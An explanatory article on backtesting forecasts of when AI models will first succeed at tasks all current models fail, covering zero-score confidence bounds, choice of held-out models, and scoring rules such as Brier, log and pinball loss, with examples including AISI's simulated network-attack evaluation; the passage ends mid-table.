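# Backtesting AI Capability Forecasts on Models Held Out of the Fit

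## Forecasting success from models that all fail

A capability forecast predicts how an AI model that nobody has tested or built yet will score on a task. Many forecasts extend a trend in scores that are already rising. Forecasting is harder when every existing model fails the task outright and the question is when a later one will first succeed. Instead of waiting for the answer, forecasters can test their method with a backtest. They fit the method only to weaker or earlier models, then compare its predictions for stronger or later models with known results.

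### Scores, compute and loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. A model that guesses at random would score about 25% on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, but close to zero on tasks such as writing a working program or breaking into a network.

Forecasters predict the score from a quantity such as training compute or pretraining loss. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats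 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses loss as its measure of scale because models of different sizes with the same loss tend to do about equally well on a task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes one exception, an experiment in which two versions of one model, given further training in a new language, ended with almost identical loss on text in that language but differed by up to seven points on benchmarks. Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text.

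Forecasters often fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to predict a score from compute, loss or release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses the form *y* = σ(*ax* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here *x* is the measure of scale, *a* sets the steepness, and the curve passes 50% at *x* = −*b*/*a*. The curve is almost flat far to the left of that point, in the floor region, where models score zero or no better than guessing.

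### A task that every model failed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, includes results for earlier models, from GPT-4o in 2024 through several generations of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5. None of these earlier models finished the attack, but Claude Mythos Preview did in 3 of 10 attempts.

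The rate of complete attacks was zero for every earlier model and then 30% for Mythos Preview. The average number of steps completed rose less abruptly, from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, to 22 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, an attack on industrial control systems. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed this second attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10.

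An older case shows how easily people misread chance-level scores. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) recounts that GPT-3 did no better than chance on it with one worked example in the prompt, and that GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested training a model of a different design. Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, also stayed at chance. Scaling up GPT-3's general design was eventually enough, as Google's PaLM scored well above chance with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

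Zeros like these matter to developers and regulators because inability is a convenient argument for safety. If a model cannot carry out a network attack, a developer can argue for releasing it without first settling whether it would refuse to or whether other safeguards would hold. But the argument applies only to the current model. A developer deciding whether to train a larger one, or a regulator deciding how soon new rules must be ready, needs to know whether the next model will also fail. Snell and colleagues make this point about policymakers, who need time to prepare for abilities such as deception or help with biological weapons. In March 2026, no publicly released model had finished AISI's network attack, but a forecast that the next model would also fail would have been wrong.

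### What a row of zeros leaves open

A single model that fails all 100 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. Medicine has long used the same bound for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit as 3/*n* for *n* patients, provided there are more than 30.

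The bound tightens slowly. It takes about 3,000 straight failures to bring it down to one in a thousand. With only 10 attempts, the number AISI ran for Opus 4.6, the exact upper limit is 26%. (That Opus 4.6 averaged only half the steps makes a rate anywhere near 26% doubtful, but this is information from outside the row of zeros.)

The textbook error bar, the observed rate *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 times √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), has zero width when there are no successes, so it shows no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type on small evaluations and describes the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals as alternatives. For 0 out of 100, their upper ends are 3.7% and 3.6%. These are a little above the one-sided bound of 3% because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in each tail.

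These bounds also apply only to the conditions under which the models were tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports zero side effects to ask how thorough the search for them was. The equivalent concern in AI testing is elicitation, the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to try to get a model's best performance. On AISI's network attack, models kept getting further as their token budget grew, up to the limit of 100 million. The two oldest models had only 10 million, so their zeros apply only to that budget.

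Suppose that three models, trained with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, each fail all 100 of their attempts, and that success follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute. Consider two curves of equal steepness (*a* = 6 per factor of ten), one reaching 50% at 10²⁶ FLOP and the other at 10²⁹. On the first curve, the strongest model has a true success rate of 0.25%, and the chance that all three models fail every attempt is 78%. On the second, that chance is practically 100%, so the observed failures hardly favour either curve. Yet for a fourth model with ten times the compute of the third, the first curve predicts a success rate of 50% and the second predicts about one in 65 million.

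More zeros from the same models would help a bit, since 3,000 failures by the strongest model would count heavily against the first curve. But they would not help rule out a steeper curve that also reaches 50% at 10²⁶. A standard maximum-likelihood fit doesn't solve the problem either. On all-zero data, the likelihood keeps increasing as the fitted curve moves to the right, so the best fit is a curve that never rises, which adds nothing to the observation that the models failed.

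Chance in training also makes success harder to forecast. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size can either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run. The share of seeds that succeed rises with model size. Developers normally train only one flagship model of a given size, so a score of zero may be the result of an unlucky seed.

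### Before and after the first success

Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. (Researchers dispute how much of this abruptness comes from the way they mark the answers.) Snell and colleagues turned the definition into a forecasting problem, emergence prediction: given only models that perform at chance level on a task, find the point in scaling at which models will start to do better. They describe performance around that point with a bent line,

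Perf = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* the floor, *A* the slope after the bend and *E* the emergence point. As long as *L* is above *E*, the first term is zero and performance equals *B*, whatever *A* and *E* may be. Scores from the floor region therefore reveal *B* and almost nothing else. All they establish about *E* is that it lies below the lowest loss reached so far. Any method that does better has to bring in information from somewhere other than the plain scores, and Snell and colleagues get theirs by finetuning the weak models on the task.

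A forecaster can fit a sigmoid once two models of different sizes score above zero. The logit of a score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), turns the sigmoid into a straight line, which two points determine. A score of exactly zero has a logit of minus infinity, so it can't be used to fit the line. Berti and colleagues cite well-known results on adding three-digit numbers, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A sigmoid fitted to the first two results against the logarithm of parameter count predicts about 99% for the third. That is 19 points too high, and two points are weak evidence for any curve. Still, the forecaster would have correctly predicted that the largest model would get most of the sums right. The 6-billion model's score alone would not have been enough for this forecast, because one point doesn't determine a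 slope.

Published results show the same gap. Snell and colleagues could predict emergence from models trained with up to about four times less compute than the first model to rise above the floor. They contrast this with GPT-4, for which OpenAI reported predictions from models trained with a thousand times less compute, on tasks where scores were already rising.

Forecasts can also be wrong when scores are already rising. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, which has risen for years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed substantially above both trends.

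### The backtest

Forecasters can't yet check a forecast about the next model, so to get evidence for a method they have to test it on a past case, where the next model is already out. A backtest has four steps.

1. Choose a cutoff, a line in compute, score or release date, with some models on each side.
2. Fit the method to the models below the cutoff and to nothing else.
3. Predict the results of the models above it, the held-out models.
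4. Score the predictions against what those models actually did.

Pimpale and colleagues ran such a test on 38 language models with published scores on six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first from a fit to all the earlier groups. Of the six methods they compared, the best predicted the leading models' scores with a root-mean-square error of 0.082, a typical miss of about 8 percentage points. A backtest of emergence prediction needs a stricter split, in which every model below the cutoff still scores at the floor and at least one model above it does not.

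A good fit to the data is much weaker evidence. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) demonstrate this in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* with an image classifier whose error fell as it saw more training images. They drew five curves, with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40, that nearly coincided over the range used for fitting, up to 500 million images. The best fit in that range was −0.24, but −0.40 was more accurate when they checked the curves against results at one to two billion images. This was a smooth curve with plenty of data, well clear of the floor. A good fit is even weaker evidence when every model scores zero, because a flat line then fits perfectly.

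Random cross-validation does hold data out, but it is also a different test from forecasting. The researcher hides a random selection of results, fits on the rest and predicts the hidden ones, so the fit will usually include models stronger than the ones it has to predict. If a large model that solves the task is in the fit, the curve's rise is already visible and the method only has to fill a gap. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Ye and colleagues that predicted language-model scores on a large collection of tasks. The predictor explained over 95% of the variance on ordinary random splits. It was less accurate on combinations of model family and task that were missing from the fit, which is closer to what a forecaster faces.

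A preregistered forecast is stronger evidence than a backtest because the forecaster fixes the method and publishes the prediction before the results exist, so nobody can adjust the method to suit them, even unwittingly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports such forecasts for 30 small language models with identical settings and different seeds. Howe predicted when each model would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, from the earlier formation of an internal component on which it depends. Howe time-stamped each prediction before its data existed. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run, and the predicted and actual times had a rank correlation of 0.977. The models were small and the precursor was known in advance, conditions that rarely hold for a dangerous ability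 in a frontier model. Testing a forecast for a frontier model can also take a long time, because someone has to build the next model first.

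## Choosing which models to hold out

The choice of which models to hold out determines what a backtest can show. Researchers usually split models by training compute, score, release date or model family, and a method can do well on one split and badly on another, even with the same benchmarks.

### Four kinds of split

In a split by training compute, the researcher fits the method to models trained with less than some number of FLOP and holds out the larger ones. This tests whether a trend among small models continues among large ones. Work on observational scaling laws, which fits curves to the scores of many developers' published models, uses such a cutoff. Snell and colleagues do something similar with checkpoints, the saved states of a model in training.

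Results for larger models are harder to predict than many other unseen results. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities* (2023), by Ye and colleagues, also tested their predictor on harder splits than the random ones on which it did well. After training on results with zero, one and two worked examples in the prompt, the predictor still explained over 90% of the variance in results with three. But it struggled to extrapolate to larger models when they held out big versions of GPT-3 and PaLM. Letting it use a tenth of the held-out results helped, but forecasters have no such results for a model that hasn't been built.

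According to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), predicting the error of larger models trained on more data requires at least two measurements along each dimension, model size and data size, and at least as many measurements in total as the curve has parameters. The fitted points must also carry a signal, so scores that are all zero are not enough, however many there are.

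A split by score puts the weaker models in the fit and holds out the stronger ones, whether their strength came from compute, better data or better training methods. The fit can then include models newer than some of the held-out ones, because a small model released this year may score lower than a large one from two years ago. Scores are also noisy, so chance can put some weaker models just above the cutoff and some stronger ones just below it.

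Splitting by release date, with models released before a cutoff in the fit and later ones held out, comes closest to a forecaster's real position. But compute, data, training methods and elicitation all change together over time, so a bad prediction doesn't show which change caused it.

In a split by family, the researcher holds out every model in one developer's line, such as Meta's Llama. Models in the same family often share an architecture and training data, so a method may do well on a new model only because the fit contains a close relative. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, checked for this while testing ways to estimate a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a tenth of the questions. They held out five families in turn, including Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The root-mean-square error of their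 best method rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points out of 100. The method had much more trouble with stronger models.

### Single cutoffs and moving windows

Economic and business forecasters commonly tested their methods on held-out later data long before anyone did so for AI. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, objected that researchers had thought about which data to use and how to measure errors, but had not formally analysed how to run the tests. This omission made their studies hard to replicate and compare. Tashman examines, among other choices, whether to forecast from a single date or to move the date forward and forecast again, and whether the fit keeps all the old data or drops some as new data arrive.

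An invented example with eight models in four periods shows how these choices work.

| Model | Period | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10²³ | 0% |
| B | 1 | 10²⁴ | 0% |
| C | 2 | 3 × 10²³ | 0% |
| D | 2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0% |
| E | 3 | 3 × 10²³ | 0% |
| F | 3 | 10²⁵ | 10% |
| G | 4 | 10²⁴ | 20% |
| H | 4 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 60% |

- With a single cutoff after period 2, the researcher fits A to D and predicts E to H.
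- With an expanding window, the researcher fits A and B to predict C and D, then A to D to predict E and F, then A to F to predict G and H.
- With a rolling window one period wide, the researcher fits A and B to predict C and D, then C and D to predict E and F, then E and F to predict G and H.

The single cutoff produces four predictions from one fit, so the result depends heavily on where the cutoff falls. Either moving window produces six predictions from three fits. The expanding window, which Pimpale and colleagues used, keeps every model and so gives a steadier curve. The rolling window drops old models, which helps if the relation between compute and score has changed since their release. But a single cutoff placed just before such a change works best for detecting it, because each new fit in a moving window partly adjusts to the change.

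Economists have no settled rule for where to place the cutoff. An earlier cutoff leaves more models to predict, which gives more evidence about accuracy, but fewer models for the fit. A researcher who tries several cutoffs and publishes only the most flattering result will make the method look better than it is, so it is safer to publish the result for every cutoff tried.

### Later models and stronger models

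Newer models are usually stronger, but a test on later models is not always a test on stronger ones. In the table, E came out after D, but it has a tenth of D's compute and also scores zero. A correct forecast that E will fail is weak evidence that the method works, since larger models had already failed. G also came out after D and with less compute, but it succeeds 20% of the time. A method that uses only compute has to predict the same score for G as for B, which is zero.

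Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how well the relation between compute and score holds over time. They took thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models on six benchmarks. Many of these were made by further training a published base model, so the researchers compared each score with the base model's pretraining compute. They divided the models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and then the three quarters through March 2025. Using a rolling window one period wide, they fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next.

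Their curve is a sigmoid,

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* · σ(*a* + *βz*),

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, *y*₀ is the floor and *y*₀ + *L* the ceiling. It aims at the 0.98 quantile, the level that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. To get there, the fitting procedure charges a model above the curve about 0.98 times its distance from the curve, and a model below it only about 0.02 times. The curve therefore rises until roughly one model in 50 remains above it.

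The researchers preferred a high-quantile curve to one through the best scores because a single odd model can distort a maximum. A one-billion-parameter model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 0.48 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 0.08. A high quantile suits a developer who wants to know what score a given budget can reliably achieve. It is less suitable for forecasting the first success, which takes only one model. In a period with 1,000 models, about 20 should lie above even a perfectly placed curve, and any of them could be the first to succeed.

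Zhang and colleagues measured coverage error, which is the share of later models scoring at or below the curve, minus 0.98. The error stayed within 2 percentage points of zero on four of the six benchmarks, which cover science questions, general knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. Too many later models scored above the curve on MATH Level 5 and, less severely, on a test of following instructions, mainly in the first of the three pairs.

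The margin of 2 points can detect a curve that is too low but not one that is too high. At most 100% of models can lie below the curve, so coverage error can't exceed +2 points, even for a flat line at a perfect score. Pinball loss, the asymmetric penalty used in fitting, does increase when the curve is too high. Averaged over all benchmarks and pairs, the sigmoid's pinball loss on later models was about 21% lower than that of the best flat line, which ignores compute, so compute did help predict what later models could attain.

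However, the test involved no extrapolation to larger models. The researchers were testing whether a curve remains valid over time, and they scored later models only if their compute fell within the range of the fitted models. On the eight models in the table, the same restriction would remove F, the first success, from the predictions for period 3.

They also evaluated about 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, released from April 2024 to March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best of these models stayed below the curves fitted to the leaderboard. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the advance came mostly from high-compute models.

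Zhang and colleagues separately estimated how the attainable score changes with parameter count and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the fitted score on MATH Level 5 rose from 0.03 at the start of their data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.52. These estimates hold parameter count fixed, but not training compute. Training a model of the same size on ten times as much text takes about ten times the compute, so part of the rise may come from longer training.

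Splitting models by compute alone can't reveal whether newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same compute. Models with the same compute fall on the same side of the cutoff, and the curve predicts the same score for all of them, so progress over time looks like scatter around the curve. If larger models also tend to be newer, the fit attributes gains from better training methods to compute. A forecast that success requires 10²⁵ FLOP could then pass a backtest on past models and still be wrong about a newer model that succeeds with 10²⁴.

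### Testing on stronger models

Bowyer and colleagues also ran a test in which the held-out models were stronger than the fitted ones. For each of seven benchmarks, they ranked the models by score, fitted their methods to 30 models drawn from either the bottom 70% or the bottom 50%, and tested the methods on the top 30%. Drawing from the bottom 50% leaves a gap between the fitted and held-out models, so the methods have to extrapolate further.

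The simplest of the eight methods tested gives the model a random tenth of the questions and reports the average, without using any other models. More structured methods use earlier models' answers to choose informative questions and estimate how the answers to those questions relate to the full score. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points for four of the eight methods.

| Method | Similar models | Fit on bottom 70% | Fit on bottom 50% |
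|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on selected questions | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Model of question difficulty and ability | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Average adjusted for the sample's difficulty | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

On similar models, the regression was the best of the eight methods, with just over half the error of the random sample. When Bowyer and colleagues fitted it to the bottom half of the models, its error was three times that of the random sample. The share of model pairs it ranked in the wrong order also rose from 8% to 24%, while the random sample's share stayed at 12%. On stronger models, six of the seven structured methods did worse than the plain average. The seventh corrects that average for whether the sampled questions look easier or harder than the rest, and its advantage was within the statistical uncertainty.

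The regression failed because it relied on patterns that hold among weak and middling models, while the random sample didn't depend on any learned pattern. Bowyer and colleagues note that such regressions tend to underpredict the best models' scores even in ordinary conditions, and that a much stronger model may get all the selected questions right.

This was also an easier problem than a capability forecast, because each method had access to the test model's answers to a tenth of the questions, and a forecaster has no answers from a model that hasn't been built. If the method that did best on similar models can be this wrong even with those answers, its accuracy on similar models is poor evidence that it can predict stronger ones.

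### The same design at the ceiling

At the top of the scale, models all solve the same tasks, so scores stop separating them, much as they do at the floor. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, describes a backtest for this situation. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release, using models from one half-year as the reference and models from the next as the targets. Each main test had seven or eight reference models and eight targets.

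They split the tasks as well as the models. The easy set contained the tasks that the three most capable reference models all solved, and the hard set contained the rest. The forecasting methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to easy tasks, so a target's score could not reveal its ability. The methods had to use these transcripts to predict how capable the target was on the hard tasks. The best method used a language model as a judge to compare pairs of transcripts. Its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every target the average ability of the reference models.

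Errors grew with the distance between a target and the strongest reference model for every method except pairwise judging, whose errors stayed about the same. This result is more informative than an average over all later models because it relates accuracy to how much stronger the target is.

But the same method failed badly in early 2025, when developers released the first widely used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On mathematics, its squared error was 0.24 for the three target models that didn't reason this way and 6.20 for the five that did. It underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's ability scale. In the simplest statistical model of this type, the chance of solving a task is σ(*θ* − *b*), where *θ* is the AI model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. With an error of that size, the method would forecast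 a 5% to 11% chance of success on a task that the AI model would really solve half the time.

A single cutoff in late 2025 would have missed the early-2025 failure. Repeating the test with cutoffs in several half-years exposed it, along with other weak periods. Across mathematics and science, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests. Averaging all ten would hide the early-2025 result, which matters most to anyone worried that the next model will be of a new kind.

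An important limit of the comparison with the floor is that some reference models had already solved some of the hard tasks. The researchers could therefore measure those models' ability on the hard set and learn how it related to their transcripts. When every model fails, there are no successes from which to learn that relationship.

### Splits for a task that every model fails

A backtest of a first success must fit only models that score at the floor, and a compute cutoff doesn't guarantee this. In the table of eight models, a cutoff at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP leaves G in the fit, even though G scores 20% and came out after F, one of the two held-out models.

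Moving windows also give fewer tests at the floor than they seem to. When the researcher predicts C and D from A and B, all four models fail the task. This step can show that a method predicts success too early, but not whether it would predict a real success. By the last step, the fit includes F and so already contains a success. Only the middle step, which predicts E and F, tests a first success. Each task has only one first success, so a researcher who wants many independent tests needs many tasks.

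On a single task, the researcher can still vary the lead between the fitted and held-out models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) isolates the effect of the lead, though not at the floor. The researchers sorted 84 models by release date into thirds and predicted the newest third twice, once from the oldest third and once from the middle third, with a few of each target model's scores revealed. Only the age of the fitted models differed, and predictions were better when those models were more recent.

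The lead should be stated in both compute and time, since a model can be far ahead in only one of them. G is two periods later than D but has a third of its compute. The lead should also be fixed in advance. Snell and colleagues measure their factor of four back from the first model to rise above the floor, and nobody knows on the forecast date which model that will be. A forecaster usually knows roughly how much compute the next model will use and when it will appear, and can choose a past cutoff with the same lead. In the example, a fit to A to D predicts F with a lead of 3.3 times in compute and one period in time, while a fit to only A and B predicts it with a lead of ten times and two periods. The second test is the relevant one for a developer about to train a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor.

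## Scoring a forecast of the first success

A backtest needs a rule for comparing the forecasts with the held-out models' results. Backtests of benchmark scores often report an average error. When most of the results are zero, a forecast that missed the only success can have a lower average error than one that predicted it.

### Average error near zero

Suppose that five held-out models, in order of increasing training compute, each make 100 attempts at a task and score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2%. One forecaster predicted zero for all five (the zero forecast). Another predicted 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3% (the rising forecast). The root-mean-square error is

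RMSE = √( (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² ),

where *xᵢ* is the predicted score and *yᵢ* the actual one. It is √(4/5), or 0.9 points, for the zero forecast and √(11/5), or 1.5 points, for the rising forecast. The zero forecast wins, although it missed the only success and took no data or method to produce.

A first success is usually a small rise in score, so failing to predict it adds little to the average error. The typical error of about 8 points in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest is a good result for scores spread between 0 and 100%, but it doesn't measure whether the method would predict a rise from 0 to 2%.

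Mean absolute error favours the zero forecast even more, with an error of 0.4 points against 1.4. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains why with a simulation of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew how the simulation worked predicted the mean price each day, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the higher squared error, 7.61 against 5.07. Predicting the median minimises expected absolute error, and predicting the mean minimises expected squared error. If a model has less than a 50% chance of any success, its median score is zero, so a forecaster judged on absolute error should predict zero even if they think success is quite possible.

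Spare-parts managers have a similar problem, because most parts don't sell in most periods. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, simulated a part with demand in 20% of periods. Always forecasting zero had a mean absolute error of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for Croston's method, the standard method for such data. Squared error ranked Croston's method first, but squared error also proved unreliable when the researchers made demand autocorrelated, so that one period's demand depended on the last. Scores in a series of models are strongly autocorrelated, with a long run of zeros and then a run of successes. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) also favors squared error over absolute error for this type of data, and it warns against percentage errors, which are undefined when the actual value is zero.

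### Error in the emergence point

Another approach is to score the predicted position of the first rise instead of its height. If *Ĉ* is the training compute at which a forecaster expects scores to leave the floor and *C* is where they really do, the error is

log₁₀ *Ĉ* − log₁₀ *C*.

A positive error means success came earlier than predicted. Researchers who measure scale by pretraining loss subtract the two losses instead, and Snell and colleagues allow a margin of 0.1 nats.

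Suppose the five models took 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 times 10²⁴ FLOP. The first success came from the fifth model, so the emergence point lies between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The rising forecast predicts a score of 1% for the first model, which puts emergence at 10²⁴ FLOP or below. That is at least 30 times too low, an error of −1.5 or worse. The RMSE of 1.5 points doesn't reveal this serious fault.

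The zero forecast can't be scored this way. It implies only that emergence lies above 10²⁶ FLOP, so its error could be close to zero or very large. To calculate an emergence error, the researcher needs a forecast that names a point, or better a range, and results that include a success. If all five models had failed, the researcher could only say that any forecast of emergence below 10²⁶ FLOP was too early.

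### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters can also give a probability that some model up to and including model M will succeed at least once. Let *x* be that probability, and let *y* be 1 if the success happens and 0 if it doesn't. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give the two most popular scores as

Brier = (*x* − *y*)²

Log = −*y* ln *x* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *x*).

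Lower is better for both scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces them to papers from 1950 and 1952. Both are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they really believe.

These scores apply to probabilities, so the predicted success rates in the example must first be converted. If a model's success rate is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The table below shows the probabilities for several models combined, and adds a third, cautious forecaster, who stated probabilities directly.

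| Some success by | Happened? | Zero forecast | Rising forecast | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | No | 0% | 63% | 2% |
| Model 2 | No | 0% | 87% | 4% |
| Model 3 | No | 0% | 98.2% | 8% |
| Model 4 | No | 0% | 99.8% | 20% |
| Model 5 | Yes | 0% | 99.99% | 40% |
| **Mean Brier score** | | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| **Mean log score** | | infinite | 2.62 | 0.26 |

The cautious forecast is best on both scores, even though it gave the success only a 40% chance. The zero forecast has a better Brier score than the rising one, because the rising forecast gave a near-100% chance of a success by model 3 or 4, and none occurred. The log score reverses that order because −ln *x* grows without limit as *x* approaches zero, so a single event that was given zero probability makes the whole average infinite.

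This happened when Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts from several agencies. The Korean agency's forecast has an infinite log score, but its Brier score of 0.184 is better than the 0.193 of a forecast from Trinity College Dublin, whose log score is an unremarkable 0.587.

The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat a forecast of zero for a very unlikely event as unforgivable. His objection has some force here, because if the zero forecast had given 0.1% each time instead of 0%, its mean log score would have been 1.38, much better than the rising forecast's. A method's ranking shouldn't depend on whether its software rounds small numbers down to zero. But a run of failures never justifies a probability of exactly zero, and a forecaster who claims one for a dangerous ability has made a real mistake.

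The Brier score penalizes that mistake only lightly. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that if an event's true probability *p*\* is below one half, a forecast of zero will on average get a better Brier score than any forecast above 2*p*\*. If a model has a 5% chance of a first success, a forecast of 0% will on average beat a forecast of 11%. The paper suggests using the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

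(The five rows in the table are not five independent tests, because a success by model 2 would also have been a success by models 3, 4 and 5.)

### Scoring upper bounds

Some methods predict an upper bound on the score, a level that it should stay below with probability *τ*. Pinball loss, which Zhang and colleagues used for their curves, compares the bound *u* with the actual score *y*:

loss = *τ*(*y* − *u*) if *y* ≥ *u*

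loss = (1 − *τ*)(*u* − *y*) if *y* < *u*.

Suppose that both original forecasts were 95% upper bounds. The zero forecast is 2 points too low for the fifth model, so its loss is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, or 0.38 per model. The rising forecast is too high by a total of 7 points over the five models, so its loss is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, or 0.07 per model. The rising forecast has a much lower loss because, at *τ* = 0.95, a point of underestimation adds 19 times as much loss as a point of overestimation. The two forecasts tie at *τ* = 7/9, and the zero forecast is better again for any bound below about 78%.

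Coverage is 80% for the zero forecast and 100% for the rising one, against a target of 95%, though five models are too few to distinguish 95% from 100%. Pinball loss also penalizes bounds that are far too high (a bound of 100% every time would give a loss of about 5 points per model). But it is a single average, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it can hide whether a bound was too high or too low and whether the errors came at low or high compute, so they also report coverage separately for different ranges of compute. This breakdown is useful near the floor, where a bound can cover every small model and miss the one large model that succeeds.

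### Missed successes and false alarms

A simpler record counts missed successes (the forecaster predicted failure but the model succeeded) and false alarms (the forecaster predicted success but the model failed). In the example, the zero forecast has one missed success and no false alarms, while the rising forecast has no missed successes and four false alarms.

These errors have very different consequences when a developer uses the forecast to argue that a model is safe. If the forecast misses a success, the developer may train or release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards and testing, and perhaps a delayed release. Repeated false alarms also teach people to ignore warnings. In earthquake forecasting, Serafini and colleagues call false alarms "crying wolf" and missed events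 "false reassurance".

Suppose a missed success costs *c*ₘ and a false alarm costs *c*_f. Preparing for success has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*_f, where *p* is the probability of success, and not preparing has an expected cost of *p c*ₘ. It is better to prepare whenever *p* is above

*θ* = *c*_f / (*c*_f + *c*ₘ).

If a missed success is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *θ* is 10%. The developer should then prepare even for a success that will probably not happen, as long as its probability is above 10%. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the matching scoring rule. It treats a forecast as an alarm if its probability is above *θ* and, up to a constant factor, adds *θ* for every false alarm and 1 − *θ* for every missed success.

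If the penalty for a false alarm is 1, the total penalty is 9 for the zero forecast, 4 for the rising forecast and 1 for the cautious forecast. The cautious forecast raises an alarm for models 4 and 5, and only the alarm for model 4 is false. The rising forecast scores better than the zero forecast whenever the penalty for a missed success is more than four times the penalty for a false alarm.

This favours a forecaster who always predicts success only if success is common enough to make constant preparation worthwhile. Suppose the next model will solve four of 100 tasks that all current models fail, and the cost ratio is still nine to one. The selective forecaster in the table predicts success on 20 tasks, including three of the four that the next model will solve.

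| Forecaster | Missed successes | False alarms | Cost on all 100 tasks | Cost on the 4 solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts success | 0 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
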